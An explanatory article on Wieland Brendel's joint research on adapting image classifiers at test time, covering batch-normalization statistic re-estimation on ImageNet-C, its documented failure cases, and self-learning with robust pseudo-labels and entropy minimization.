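# Wieland Brendel's work on adapting vision models at test time

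## The problem of shifted images and Brendel's part in the work

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained machine-learning model, while it is in use, to data unlike the data it learned from. It uses no labels and does not return to the training set. Wieland Brendel, a machine-vision researcher in Tübingen, Germany, is joint senior author of two papers on adapting image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recomputed some statistics stored in the network and left the rest of the network unchanged. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) trained the network further on its own predictions. The journal version of the second paper followed in 2022.

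Both papers start from the problem that a classifier can be accurate on clean photographs but poor on the same photographs with some blur, noise or fog added. Schneider and colleagues give three cases where this would matter: a hospital takes X-rays or scans tissue slides on a different machine from the one that produced the training images, dirt collects on a camera that inspects factory parts, or a self-driving car drives into a sandstorm. People cope with such changes fairly well, but the classifiers of the time did not. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers use as a standard test case, gets about 76% of clean test photographs right but averages 39% on corrupted copies of them. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), including Brendel, found in *Benchmarking robustness in object detection* that corruption also cut standard programs for locating objects in street scenes and other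 pictures to between 30% and 60% of their original performance.

A network learns whatever patterns in the training pixels separate the classes, and training on clean photographs does nothing to discourage patterns that blur would wipe out. If this is why accuracy falls on shifted images, the network needs different weights. But the useful patterns might survive the blur and only come through weaker or stronger than in training, in which case rescaling them would be enough. Schneider and colleagues hypothesized that rescaling would be enough at least for blur, noise, fog and similar corruptions. Their method recovered much of the lost accuracy by correcting a few statistics, which they took as evidence that the features had survived. On some collections of naturally difficult photographs the method barely helped, and there they concluded that the features themselves were the problem.

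### Distribution shift and covariate shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on, called the source, and the data it is used on, called the target. In the hospital example, the old scanner's images are the source and the new scanner's images are the target.

Covariate shift is a narrower idea. Write *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, and *p*ₛ and *p*ₜ for the probabilities in the source and the target. Covariate shift holds when

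$$p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_s(x) \neq p_t(x).$$

Under this definition, the mix of images changes, but the correct label for any given image does not. For example, foggy pictures may be rare in the source and common in the target, but a dog in fog is still labelled as a dog. The definition excludes cases where the labels change meaning, as they would if a factory tightened its standard for what counts as a defect. This restriction matters for any method that works without labels, because unlabelled images could not reveal that the standard had changed.

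### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Most of the evidence in both papers comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It is based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 images for validation. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 test corruptions to the validation images, each at five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of the validation set. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy compression). Four further corruptions are held out so that researchers can choose their settings without using the test corruptions.

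The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let *E*(*c*, *s*) be the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption *c* at severity *s*. Then

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(c,s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,s)}.$$

For each corruption, one adds up the model's error rates at the five severities and divides the total by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100% and lower is better. The division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also means that the mCE is not the percentage of images a model gets wrong. Plain ResNet-50, for example, has an mCE of 76.7% but gets about 61% of the images wrong. Schneider and colleagues point out that mCE is only one possible way to average, and they also report ordinary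 accuracy.

Whether an image counts as shifted depends on the model's training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), including Brendel, argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on images from across the web. They searched LAION-400M, a web-scraped collection, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. They also measured a standard distance between the image features of two datasets. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their own benchmark, which uses stranger distortions such as mosaics of other pictures and bent vertical strips, was about 70 away. A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has seen many blurry pictures. ImageNet-C still tests what its designers intended for networks trained on ImageNet alone, which make up most of those in the 2020 paper.

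### What batch normalization computes

The 2020 method acts on batch normalization (BN), a component of almost all leading image classifiers of the time. An image network passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which produces a set of feature channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the picture. A BN layer keeps these numbers in a standard range.

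During training the network processes images in batches. For each channel, the BN layer pools the values from every position in every image of the batch and computes their mean μ and variance σ². It subtracts the mean from each value *z* and divides by the square root of the variance, which leaves the channel with mean zero and variance one. Then it applies a scale γ and a shift β, both of which the network learns:

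$$z' = \gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2}} + \beta.$$

(Real implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) The learned scale and shift are the affine parameters.

After training, the layer stops computing the mean and variance from the batch and uses stored values instead, usually a running average from the training data. This way, the prediction for one image does not depend on which other images are in the batch. The drawback is that the stored values describe the source data.

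Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean photographs. Fog reduces the contrast, and the channel's mean drops to 3 and its standard deviation to 1. The layer still subtracts 4 and divides by 2, so its normalized values have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the rest of the network was trained on a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The next layer computes its features from these off-scale inputs, then its own BN layer normalizes them with outdated statistics, and the same happens in each later layer.

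Schneider and colleagues hypothesize that much of the shift between clean and corrupted images, such as foggy ones, shows up in the mean and variance of each channel. If fog changed nothing else, measuring both on foggy images and using those values would be enough to correct for it. They distinguish this hypothesis from a similar claim by Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced batch normalization in 2015 and suggested that it speeds up training by reducing the shifts that layers cause in one another as they learn. Schneider and colleagues take no position on that claim. Their 2020 paper is about a network that has finished training and is then given different images.

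### The case against testing each image alone

Measuring the mean and variance of foggy images requires a sample of them, but in the usual ImageNet-C evaluation the model handles each image separately. It carries nothing over to the next image, even if the next thousand have the same corruption. Schneider and colleagues call this the ad hoc scenario and argue that it understates how well models could do in many applications, though not all. A medical scanner stays the same from one patient to the next, dirt stays on a lens until someone wipes it off, and a sandstorm lasts for many video frames. In each case the system collects unlabelled examples of the corruption, so a test that discards them is stricter than the real task.

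They therefore propose running the benchmark under three conditions. They split the 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity into batches of *n*, and the model may use the whole unlabeled batch before making predictions.

- **Ad hoc:** *n* = 1, the customary test.
- **Partial adaptation:** *n* = 8, which measures how far a model gets with only a few examples.
- **Full adaptation:** *n* = 50,000, where the model may use every image with that corruption and severity.

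Scoring then proceeds as before. The authors' own experiments depart slightly from this scheme, since in the main comparison only the plain ResNet-50 adapted to all 50,000 images, while the other models used 4,096. The choice of condition matters a good deal. Re-estimating the BN statistics lowers that ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 65.0% with eight images and to 62.2% with the full set. The authors ask researchers to report adapted scores alongside the ad hoc scores whenever they publish results on corruption benchmarks.

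The proposal's weak point is that it assumes corruptions are as persistent as possible, which favors adaptation, because every batch holds a single corruption at a single severity. When the authors shuffled all the corruptions and severities together as a check, the benefit nearly vanished, with ResNet-50's error falling only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The assumption is reasonable for the scanner or the dirty lens, where the damage does persist. But an adapted score is informative only about uses of that kind, and Rusak and colleagues say in their paper that ad hoc testing remains the relevant test where very different shifts arrive in an unpredictable order.

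Rusak and colleagues also explain why one would want to adapt a model without its original training data. An older approach, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains a model on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together. This gives the best conditions for adapting, but it is often impractical. A computer in a car cannot retrain on the full dataset each time the weather changes. A company that sells inspection software may not want to give customers its training images. The developers of a hospital system may not know which scanner it will be used with, and the law or hospital rules may stop them from pooling images across sites. Test-time adaptation also uses target images, but it needs only the trained model, not the source images.

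### Brendel's role and the aim of his group

Brendel trained as a physicist in Regensburg and completed a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Paris in 2014. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where he is now a fellow, he then joined Matthias Bethge's group at the University of Tübingen and became an independent group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2022. He also co-founded a start-up for visual quality control, so the problem of a dirty factory camera is relevant to his own business.

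Both methods were joint work. Steffen Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Robust machine learning for neuroscientific inference* (2024), lists each person's contributions to the 2020 paper. Schneider conceived the project and formulated the BN method, and he and Evgenia Rusak ran the experiments. Brendel suggested the partial adaptation setting, gave input on the experiments, helped write the manuscript, and shared the advising equally with Bethge and Oliver Bringmann. According to the contribution statement of the 2022 paper, Schneider and Rusak conceived that project with suggestions from Bethge and Brendel. Brendel also supported the large-scale experiments, made suggestions for a new test dataset, and wrote the first draft with Rusak and Schneider.

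The work fits a broader programme at his group, the Brendel Lab, which wants to build "machine vision systems that see and understand the world like humans". The lab attributes the failures of present systems to shortcut learning, the tendency of neural networks to learn statistical regularities that suffice for the task instead of the underlying structure of the scene. Test-time adaptation is a modest tool relative to the lab's goal, because rescaling a channel only lets the network keep using the features it has, without replacing shortcuts with an understanding of the scene.

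Brendel's later work has returned to comparing models directly with people. Li and colleagues showed their distorted pictures to 19 volunteers in a laboratory, over 11,400 trials, and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. But the models did not make the same mistakes as the people, so better scores had not made their vision more human-like. The abstract of his 2025 guest lecture, the University of Freiburg's *Robustness and Generalisation in the Era of Web-Scale Data* (2025), extends the same interest to large web-trained models, and ML Anthology's *Brendel, Wieland* lists a 2026 paper, again with Rusak, on bringing the behaviour of vision models closer to that of people.

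Some of the funding for this research came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that recommended 590,000 dollars over three years for Brendel's early-career work on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Schneider and colleagues are more guarded about that link in the broader-impact statement of their 2020 paper. They write that robust vision can make systems safer and more reliable, including in cars and health care, but that it could also serve surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that factory automation could lead to job losses. They also warn of automation bias, or undue trust in vision models. A model that handles blur and fog well might still fail quickly on something slightly different, such as reflections off a surface, and they describe when to rely on its decisions as an open question.

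## Re-estimating batch normalization statistics

If thousands of foggy images are available, each channel's stored training mean and variance can be replaced with values measured on those images. Estimates from only a handful of images are noisy, so Schneider and colleagues combine these estimates with the training values.

### The blending rule

Let μₛ and σₛ² be a channel's mean and variance on the training data, and let μₜ and σₜ² be the values measured on *n* test images. The training values get the weight *w* = *N*/(*N* + *n*), the test values get the rest, and the adapted layer normalizes with

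$$\bar{\mu} = w\,\mu_s + (1-w)\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = w\,\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\,\sigma_t^2.$$

*N* is a pseudo sample size that gives the training statistics as much weight as *N* test images. Setting *N* to zero ignores the training statistics, and a very large *N* gives back the unadapted network.

Suppose a channel had mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and has mean 2 and variance 4 over 16 test images. With *N* = 16, the training and test statistics get equal weight, so the blended mean is 1 and the blended variance is 2.5. The unadapted layer normalizes an activation of 4 to 4.0, an extreme value for the training data. Using the test statistics alone gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1.0, and using the blend gives (4 − 1)/√2.5, or about 1.9. The layer then applies its learned scale and shift as before.

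In common software, the version with *N* = 0 takes only a few lines of code to switch the BN layers back to their training behaviour. The authors warn users to shuffle the test images first, so that each batch contains a mix of classes. If memory is too small for a large batch, a running average over the test images seen so far comes close to adapting on the full set, even when the images arrive one at a time.

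### Choosing *N*

The right *N* depends on how many test images there are. These are some of the mean corruption errors (mCE, in percent) that the authors measured for ResNet-50, which scores 76.7% unadapted:

| Test images *n* | *N* = 1 | *N* = 16 | *N* = 64 | *N* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
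| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 61.9 |

The network does worse than AlexNet with one image and *N* = 1, but *N* hardly matters when there are hundreds of images. The authors recommend values from 8 to 128 for fewer than 32 images, and say that *N* = 0 works well with about 100 or more.

They also give a theoretical account of the trade-off, based on the Wasserstein distance. For two bell curves, the square of this distance is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. The authors ask how far, on average, the blended statistics lie from the true target statistics. They cannot compute the answer exactly because it involves the average of a square root, so they prove a lower and an upper bound. The part that concerns the mean is simple:

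$$w^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n},$$

where μₜ and σₜ² now stand for the true target values. The first term is the error from leaning on outdated training statistics, and it grows with *N*. The second is the sampling noise from having only *n* images, and it shrinks as *N* grows.

Minimizing the sum gives *N* = σₜ²/(μₜ − μₛ)². For a channel whose mean has moved by a quarter of its standard deviation, the best *N* is 16. In the worked example above, where the mean moved by a full standard deviation, the best *N* for estimating the mean would be 1. A single *N* for the whole network is therefore a compromise between channels that have moved a lot and those that have barely moved. The model treats activations as independent draws from a bell curve and ignores the structure of the network, and the authors claim only a qualitative match with their measurements.

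The same distance between training and test statistics roughly predicts accuracy without labels. Within a family of corruptions, error rises almost linearly with this distance. The authors fitted a line to one held-out corruption per family and used it to predict the unadapted network's error on the others. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for noise and 11 for blur and weather, which is accurate enough to flag a serious problem but not to certify a model.

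### Where the idea came from

In 2020, Schneider and colleagues presented the technique as a well-known tool. Li, Wang and colleagues had introduced it as AdaBN in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016). They hypothesized that a network's weights store its knowledge of the labels, while its BN statistics store what is specific to the dataset. In a pilot experiment, they fed an ImageNet-trained network batches of 64 images, with each batch drawn from one of two collections that had the same classes. A linear classifier could identify a batch's collection almost perfectly from one layer's means and variances. But AdaBN raised average accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.7% on Office-31, a small benchmark with pictures from three sources.

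Several groups tried the technique on corrupted images at about the same time. In June 2020, Nado, Padhy and colleagues reported an mCE of 60.28% with ResNet-50 in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, and found that batches of about 100 images were enough. They also reused the statistics from the first batch of each corruption for every later batch, with very little loss in performance. A prediction therefore need not depend on the other images in its batch.

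In the same month, *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) used re-estimation as the first step of a method that also trains part of the network. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a ten-class set of small images, re-estimation alone cut the error at the highest severity from 40.8% to 17.3%. In October, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported that re-estimation with 32 images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%.

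Four groups agree on the basic result, so there is little doubt about it. Schneider and colleagues ran the large study of which models the technique helps and under which shifts, and they proposed testing models under partial and full adaptation.

### The gains on ImageNet-C

Adapting to a single image with *N* = 16 lowered plain ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%, more than a third of the gain from full adaptation, so some adaptation is possible even in the customary one-image test. Adaptation also improved all 25 ImageNet classifiers in torchvision, a standard library of pre-trained vision models, typically by about ten points.

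The technique also helped networks that training had already made robust. DeepAugment and AugMix distort training pictures so that a network learns to cope with variety. The technique lowered the ImageNet-C score of a ResNet-50 trained with both from 53.6% to 45.4%, the best for that architecture in 2020. The best ResNet-50 without adaptation scored 52.3%.

One might suspect that BN itself causes the weakness, and that a network without it would need no correction. The authors checked this by training networks with two alternatives. GroupNorm computes its mean and variance over groups of channels within a single image, so it stores no training statistics. Fixup removes the normalization layers and relies on carefully chosen starting weights. The mCE scores, in percent, were:

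| Normalization | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN, unadapted | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| GroupNorm | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| Fixup (none) | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| BN, adapted | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |

Both alternatives beat unadapted BN, but adapted BN beats them by 7 to 10 points. The authors suggest that corruption shifts the activations in all these networks. In a BN network the shift appears in each channel's mean and variance, which can be measured again, while in the others it is mixed into the ordinary weights and is harder to correct.

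The authors took the gains from adaptation as evidence that useful features survive in the corrupted images, which seems right. They also say that changes in the mean and variance can explain most of the lost performance, but their own accuracies do not quite support this. Corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 percentage points, and full adaptation recovers 11.5 of them, roughly a third. The rest of the loss could come from information that the corruption destroyed, or from features that would need different weights.

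### Images on which it does not help

The gain nearly disappeared when the authors shuffled the corruptions together. Error also stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. Adaptation brought no improvement on ImageNet-V2, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet and has no systematic shift to correct. Nado and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell from 62.02% to 58.32%.

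ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. Adaptation lowered the error only from 78.2% to 76.0%, while a GroupNorm network had an error of 70.8% without adaptation. The authors argue that the method needs a systematic shift, one that many images share, and that each ObjectNet image differs from the norm in its own way. Adaptation helped more on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other artistic renditions, where it lowered the error from 63.8% to 59.9%.

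Very large training sets also removed the benefit. A ResNeXt-101 network trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6% to 56.7% mCE. The same architecture, pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, moved from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues saw a similar loss with Noisy Student, a model trained with 300 million extra images. They suspect that such a large collection already contains many images that resemble the corruptions, so the stored statistics are better than those estimated from a small test batch. Rusak and colleagues later improved an Instagram-trained model, but they had to train it further on its own predictions.

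The method also requires BN layers. Many newer networks use LayerNorm, which normalizes within each sample and so has no batch statistics to replace. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) classifies these networks as incompatible with methods built around BN.

### Burns and Steinhardt's objection

Neither Schneider and colleagues nor Nado and colleagues had worked out in detail why the method succeeds on some shifts and fails on others. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, took up that question. Write *x* for the grid of values that a channel produces for one image. Re-estimating the mean and variance exactly undoes a shift of the form

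$$\hat{x} = a\,x + b$$

provided that *a* and *b* are the same for every image and at every position in the grid. They illustrate why real shifts sometimes look like this. Suppose green is a sign of a frog, and then every picture turns greener. "Somewhat green" no longer means much, but "very green" still does, and subtracting the new mean makes exactly that adjustment. Similarly, blur weakens the response of an edge detector, and dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation turns the signal back up.

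When a shift affects some images or some positions differently from others, the correction can do damage. The simplest case is a change in how common the classes are. Take a single feature and two equally common classes, one centred at −2 and the other at +2, each with standard deviation 1. The classifier picks the class by the sign of the feature and is wrong about 2% of the time. Now let the first class make up 7/8 of the test data. Its images look just as they did before, and the classifier still works. But the overall mean has moved to

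$$\tfrac{7}{8}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{8}(2) = -1.5,$$

and the method adds 1.5 to every value to bring the mean back to zero. The common class is now centred at −0.5, close to the decision boundary, and its error rises from about 2% to 31%. From the mean alone, the method cannot tell whether fog moved every image or one class became more common.

Burns and Steinhardt reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10-C by adapting to only some of the ten classes. With a single class present, accuracy fell below 50%. Most of the harm came from the deep layers, whose features are more class-specific. Accuracy stayed high when they left the last 16 of the 37 BN layers unadapted. Shuffling the test images, as Schneider and colleagues advise, helps when the images are sorted by class, but not when the target data as a whole have different class frequencies.

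*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) describes the same problem outside the laboratory, in three real collections of diseased leaves where the diseases occur at different rates. AdaBN made the classifiers worse, and the harm tended to grow with the difference in rates (rank correlation 0.62). ResNet-50, the deepest of the three networks, was harmed most. This is weak evidence about depth, because there were only three architectures and they differ in many other ways, but it fits what Burns and Steinhardt found inside one network.

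In their second failure case, the class frequencies stay the same, but a black border covers all but the central quarter of each image's area. Adaptation lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The border shifts a channel's average away from its usual value, and the layer compensates by changing the whole grid, including the activations in the centre that had been fine.

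A similar mismatch can reduce accuracy on clean images. Training usually includes random cropping, which leaves blank margins on some images, but testing does not. AdaBN corrects for the missing margins as if they were a shift, which lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 92.8%. Cropping the test images in the same way while measuring the statistics restored accuracy to 94.8%. On ImageNet-C, however, this cropping reduced the gain from AdaBN, with accuracy at 43.3% instead of 46.9%.

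Burns and Steinhardt conclude that BN adaptation mostly corrects for changes in texture and style, and they doubt that anyone should trust it in high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars. They worry that an operator facing an unforeseen shift may not be able to easily check whether the shift affects all images and positions alike. Schneider and colleagues had written that the method "should always be used" when a vision system is likely to meet out-of-domain images. That advice is too broad even by their own account, since they say in the same paper that the method helps only with systematic shifts.

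The restriction to systematic shifts is still too loose, because adaptation hurt performance even when every picture had the same black border. The same problem may affect one of the 2020 paper's own examples, a dirty lens. A film of dust over the whole lens may act much like fog, but a lump of dirt in one corner is closer to the border. Anyone using the method on a factory camera would have to test it with that kind of dirt.

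### When adaptation helps and harms in recent tests

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (August 2026), Guha Majumdar and Saha examined how often the method lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a standard benchmark. They ran one network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, with 10,000 images for each. Re-estimating the statistics in batches of 200 raised accuracy by 12.17 percentage points on average. The gain was largest where the network was least accurate. Accuracy rose from 86.90% to 90.37% at the mildest severity and from 56.49% to 79.56% at the strongest. It rose by about 26 points on noise corruptions and by fewer than 5 on weather corruptions. In the hardest case, heavy impulse noise, it rose from 27.08% to 63.73%.

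Adaptation reduced accuracy in 7 of the 75 conditions. All seven were mild or moderate changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses look small beside the gains. At the lowest brightness setting, for example, accuracy fell by 0.79 points. On this evidence, users who expect heavy noise or blur have much to gain from adaptation, while those with nearly clean images could reasonably skip it. But every batch in the main test had a single corruption that covered the whole image, and the classes were balanced overall, so the study does not answer Burns and Steinhardt. Its authors also note that they tested only one model on one benchmark.

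They also varied the batch size on six of the corruptions. Accuracy was 68.51% without adaptation, 82.27% with batches of 32, 83.35% with 128 and 83.62% with 512, so small batches gave most of the benefit, as they did in 2020. Small batches can work less well on other data. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) uses microscope images of cells from different experimental runs. On these images, methods that update BN statistics did worse with small batches, and their results varied widely over ten repetitions.

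Later researchers have tried to refine the blend of training and test statistics. The 2026 survey describes one method that sets the weight of the test statistics separately for each layer, based on how far that layer has shifted, and another that computes statistics for each image so that a run of similar images does less harm. Mixed data remain a problem. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that networks with GroupNorm or LayerNorm adapt more stably than BN networks when shifts are mixed, batches are small or classes are unbalanced. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (November 2026) still attributes most of the gain from test-time adaptation on BN networks to re-estimated statistics, but warns that they can be counter-productive when a batch mixes images from several domains.

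## Training on the model's own predictions

Re-estimating the BN statistics changes no learned weights and recovers about a third of the accuracy that ResNet-50 loses on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues asked how much more a network could recover if it also trained on the test images, using its own predictions in place of the missing labels. They call this self-learning, a term they took from a 1968 paper by Yakov Tsypkin, who used it for learning without outside feedback on whether a response was correct.

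### One adaptation step

Suppose ResNet-50 receives a batch of 128 foggy photographs. Each BN layer normalizes with the mean and variance of the current batch, much as in the 2020 method. The last layer gives each image a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A loss function computes a single number from these probabilities alone. The training program then works out how this number depends on each affine parameter (scale or shift) and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the number. All the other weights stay fixed, and the next batch goes through the updated network.

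Training on these predictions probably helps, even though the network is never told which ones are right, because all images share the same affine parameters. If most of the confident predictions on foggy pictures are correct, parameter changes that strengthen them will tend to amplify the channels that still work in fog, and those channels also help with the pictures the network was unsure about. Wrong predictions reinforce themselves in the same way, so the result depends heavily on how accurate the predictions are at the start.

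### Four ways to compute the loss

Pseudo-labelling involves two copies of the network. The teacher makes predictions, the student trains on them, and from time to time the student's weights replace the teacher's. Let *t*ⱼ be the teacher's probability for class *j*, let *p*ⱼ be the student's, and let *i* be the class that the teacher finds most probable. Hard pseudo-labelling treats *i* as if it were the correct label and applies cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers:

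$$\ell_{\text{hard}} = -\log p_i.$$

Soft pseudo-labelling keeps all of the teacher's probabilities:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_j t_j \log p_j.$$

Entropy minimization (ENT), the method behind Tent, drops the separate teacher and uses the student's probabilities in both places:

$$\ell_{\text{ENT}} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

Entropy is large when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one class has all the probability. If the network assigns a picture a 60% probability of being a dog, 30% a wolf and 10% a fox, the entropy is 0.90. At 80%, 15% and 5% it is 0.61, so lowering the entropy makes the network more confident.

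With soft pseudo-labels, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for class *j* is *p*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ. This is a weakness, because the slope is zero whenever the student agrees with the teacher, and the two start out as identical copies. In the paper's tests on the held-out corruptions, soft pseudo-labelling reached an mCE of 60.1%, barely better than the 60.2% from re-estimated statistics alone.

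Hard pseudo-labels do push the student, but some of them are wrong, and cross-entropy pushes hardest where the student gives the label a low probability. The authors therefore propose robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), which keeps the hard label but uses a loss that Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu had introduced in 2018 for training on unreliable labels, the generalized cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{RPL}} = \frac{1 - p_i^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

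Its gradient shows why it tolerates mistakes:

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{RPL}} = -p_i^{\,q-1}\,\nabla p_i = p_i^{\,q}\,\nabla(-\log p_i).$$

This is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by *p*ᵢ to the power *q*. With *q* = 0.8, a label to which the student gives probability 0.1 gets a weight of 0.16, and a label with probability 0.9 gets 0.92. As *q* approaches zero, every weight approaches one and the loss approaches cross-entropy. The authors used 0.8 for all their models, but the choice hardly matters, since values from 0.5 to 0.9 all gave a held-out mCE between 49.1% and 49.5%. The weighting protects only against errors the network is unsure about, because a wrong label that it holds with 90% confidence still counts almost in full.

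### Results on the standard benchmarks

Self-learning has several settings, above all the learning rate and the number of passes through the test images. Rusak and colleagues tuned them on the four held-out corruptions of ImageNet-C (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, changed colour saturation and spatter), for which they used the labels. They then kept the settings fixed for the 15 test corruptions and for the other large datasets. For ResNet-50 this meant five passes with RPL and one with ENT. These were the main results, with mCE for ImageNet-C and plain error for the other two benchmarks, all in percent:

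| Benchmark and model | Unadapted | RPL | ENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 43.2 | 44.3 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram | 51.7 | 40.9 | 40.8 |
| ImageNet-C, EfficientNet-L2 | 28.3 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | 63.8 | 54.1 | 56.1 |
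| ImageNet-R, EfficientNet-L2 | 23.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| ImageNet-A, EfficientNet-L2 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

Re-estimated statistics had brought ResNet-50 to 62.2%, so training the affine parameters gained nearly 12 points more. The network's existing features were therefore enough to recover at least part of the loss that remained after the 2020 method. Three runs with different random seeds varied by only a few hundredths of a point. The advance is clearest for the Instagram-trained model, because the 2020 method had not improved it.

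EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million extra images, was the strongest model of the period on these benchmarks. Its results with RPL were the best then known on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. An mCE of 22.0% means it misclassified 17.1% of the corrupted images, compared with 11.6% of clean ones. The 28.3% in the table is its developers' published figure. The authors' own copy scored 28.9% before adaptation, so the improvement was slightly larger than the table shows.

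On ImageNet-A, the accuracy of a plain ResNet-50 rose only from 0% to 0.13%, roughly what random guessing would achieve. The benchmark's design made all of the network's first pseudo-labels false.

On small datasets, ENT did better than RPL. ENT lowered a WideResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.5% to 13.3%, and RPL lowered it to 13.7%. Re-estimating statistics alone lowered it to 14.4%, so training contributed little here. In 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha reproduced the benefit of entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C and found that it grows sharply with the severity of the corruption.

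Careful tuning accounts for some of the advantage over earlier work. Tent, which also minimizes entropy, scored 53.5% with ResNet-50, while the authors' tuned ENT scored 51.6%. EATA, a variant of Tent that skips uncertain images and limits forgetting, scored 51.2%. The authors write that both of their methods beat EATA, but their figures support this only for RPL.

Some rival methods beat both RPL and ENT. On the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C, Chaithanya Mummadi and colleagues cut ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 46.9%, while RPL reached 54.6% and ENT 54.7%. They replaced the entropy with a loss that keeps training the network on images it already classifies confidently, added a term that rewards varied predictions, and put a trainable module in front of the network to undo part of the corruption. On CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-50, a method called TTT+++ reached 9.8% error and ENT 12.4%,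 although TTT+++ needs a special loss during the original training. Rusak and colleagues saw these results as a sign that self-learning could be extended. They had deliberately left out such additions to test how well the plain version would work.

### Which parts of the method matter

The authors varied one choice at a time with ResNet-50 on the held-out corruptions, where the unadapted network has an mCE of 69.5%. Training only the affine parameters with RPL lowered this to 48.9%, training the whole network to 51.5%, and training only the last layer to 60.2%, which is no better than re-estimating the statistics without any training. The paper gives the number of affine parameters as 5,300, but this looks like a slip, because the architecture implies about 53,000, the figure in the 2020 paper. Either way, the method changes well under 1% of the network's 26 million parameters.

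Many users of pseudo-labels discard predictions below a confidence threshold. This helped with ordinary hard labels, where a threshold of 0.5 lowered the error from 53.8% to 51.9%. RPL worked best with no threshold (49.7%, against 51.8% with a threshold of 0.9), presumably because its loss already gives doubtful labels less weight while still letting the model learn a little from them. Updating the teacher often also helped. The error was 54.0% with a teacher that never changed, 49.7% with one replaced after each pass, and 49.2% with one replaced after every step. Batches of 16 images gave an error of 53.8%, five points higher than batches of 128.

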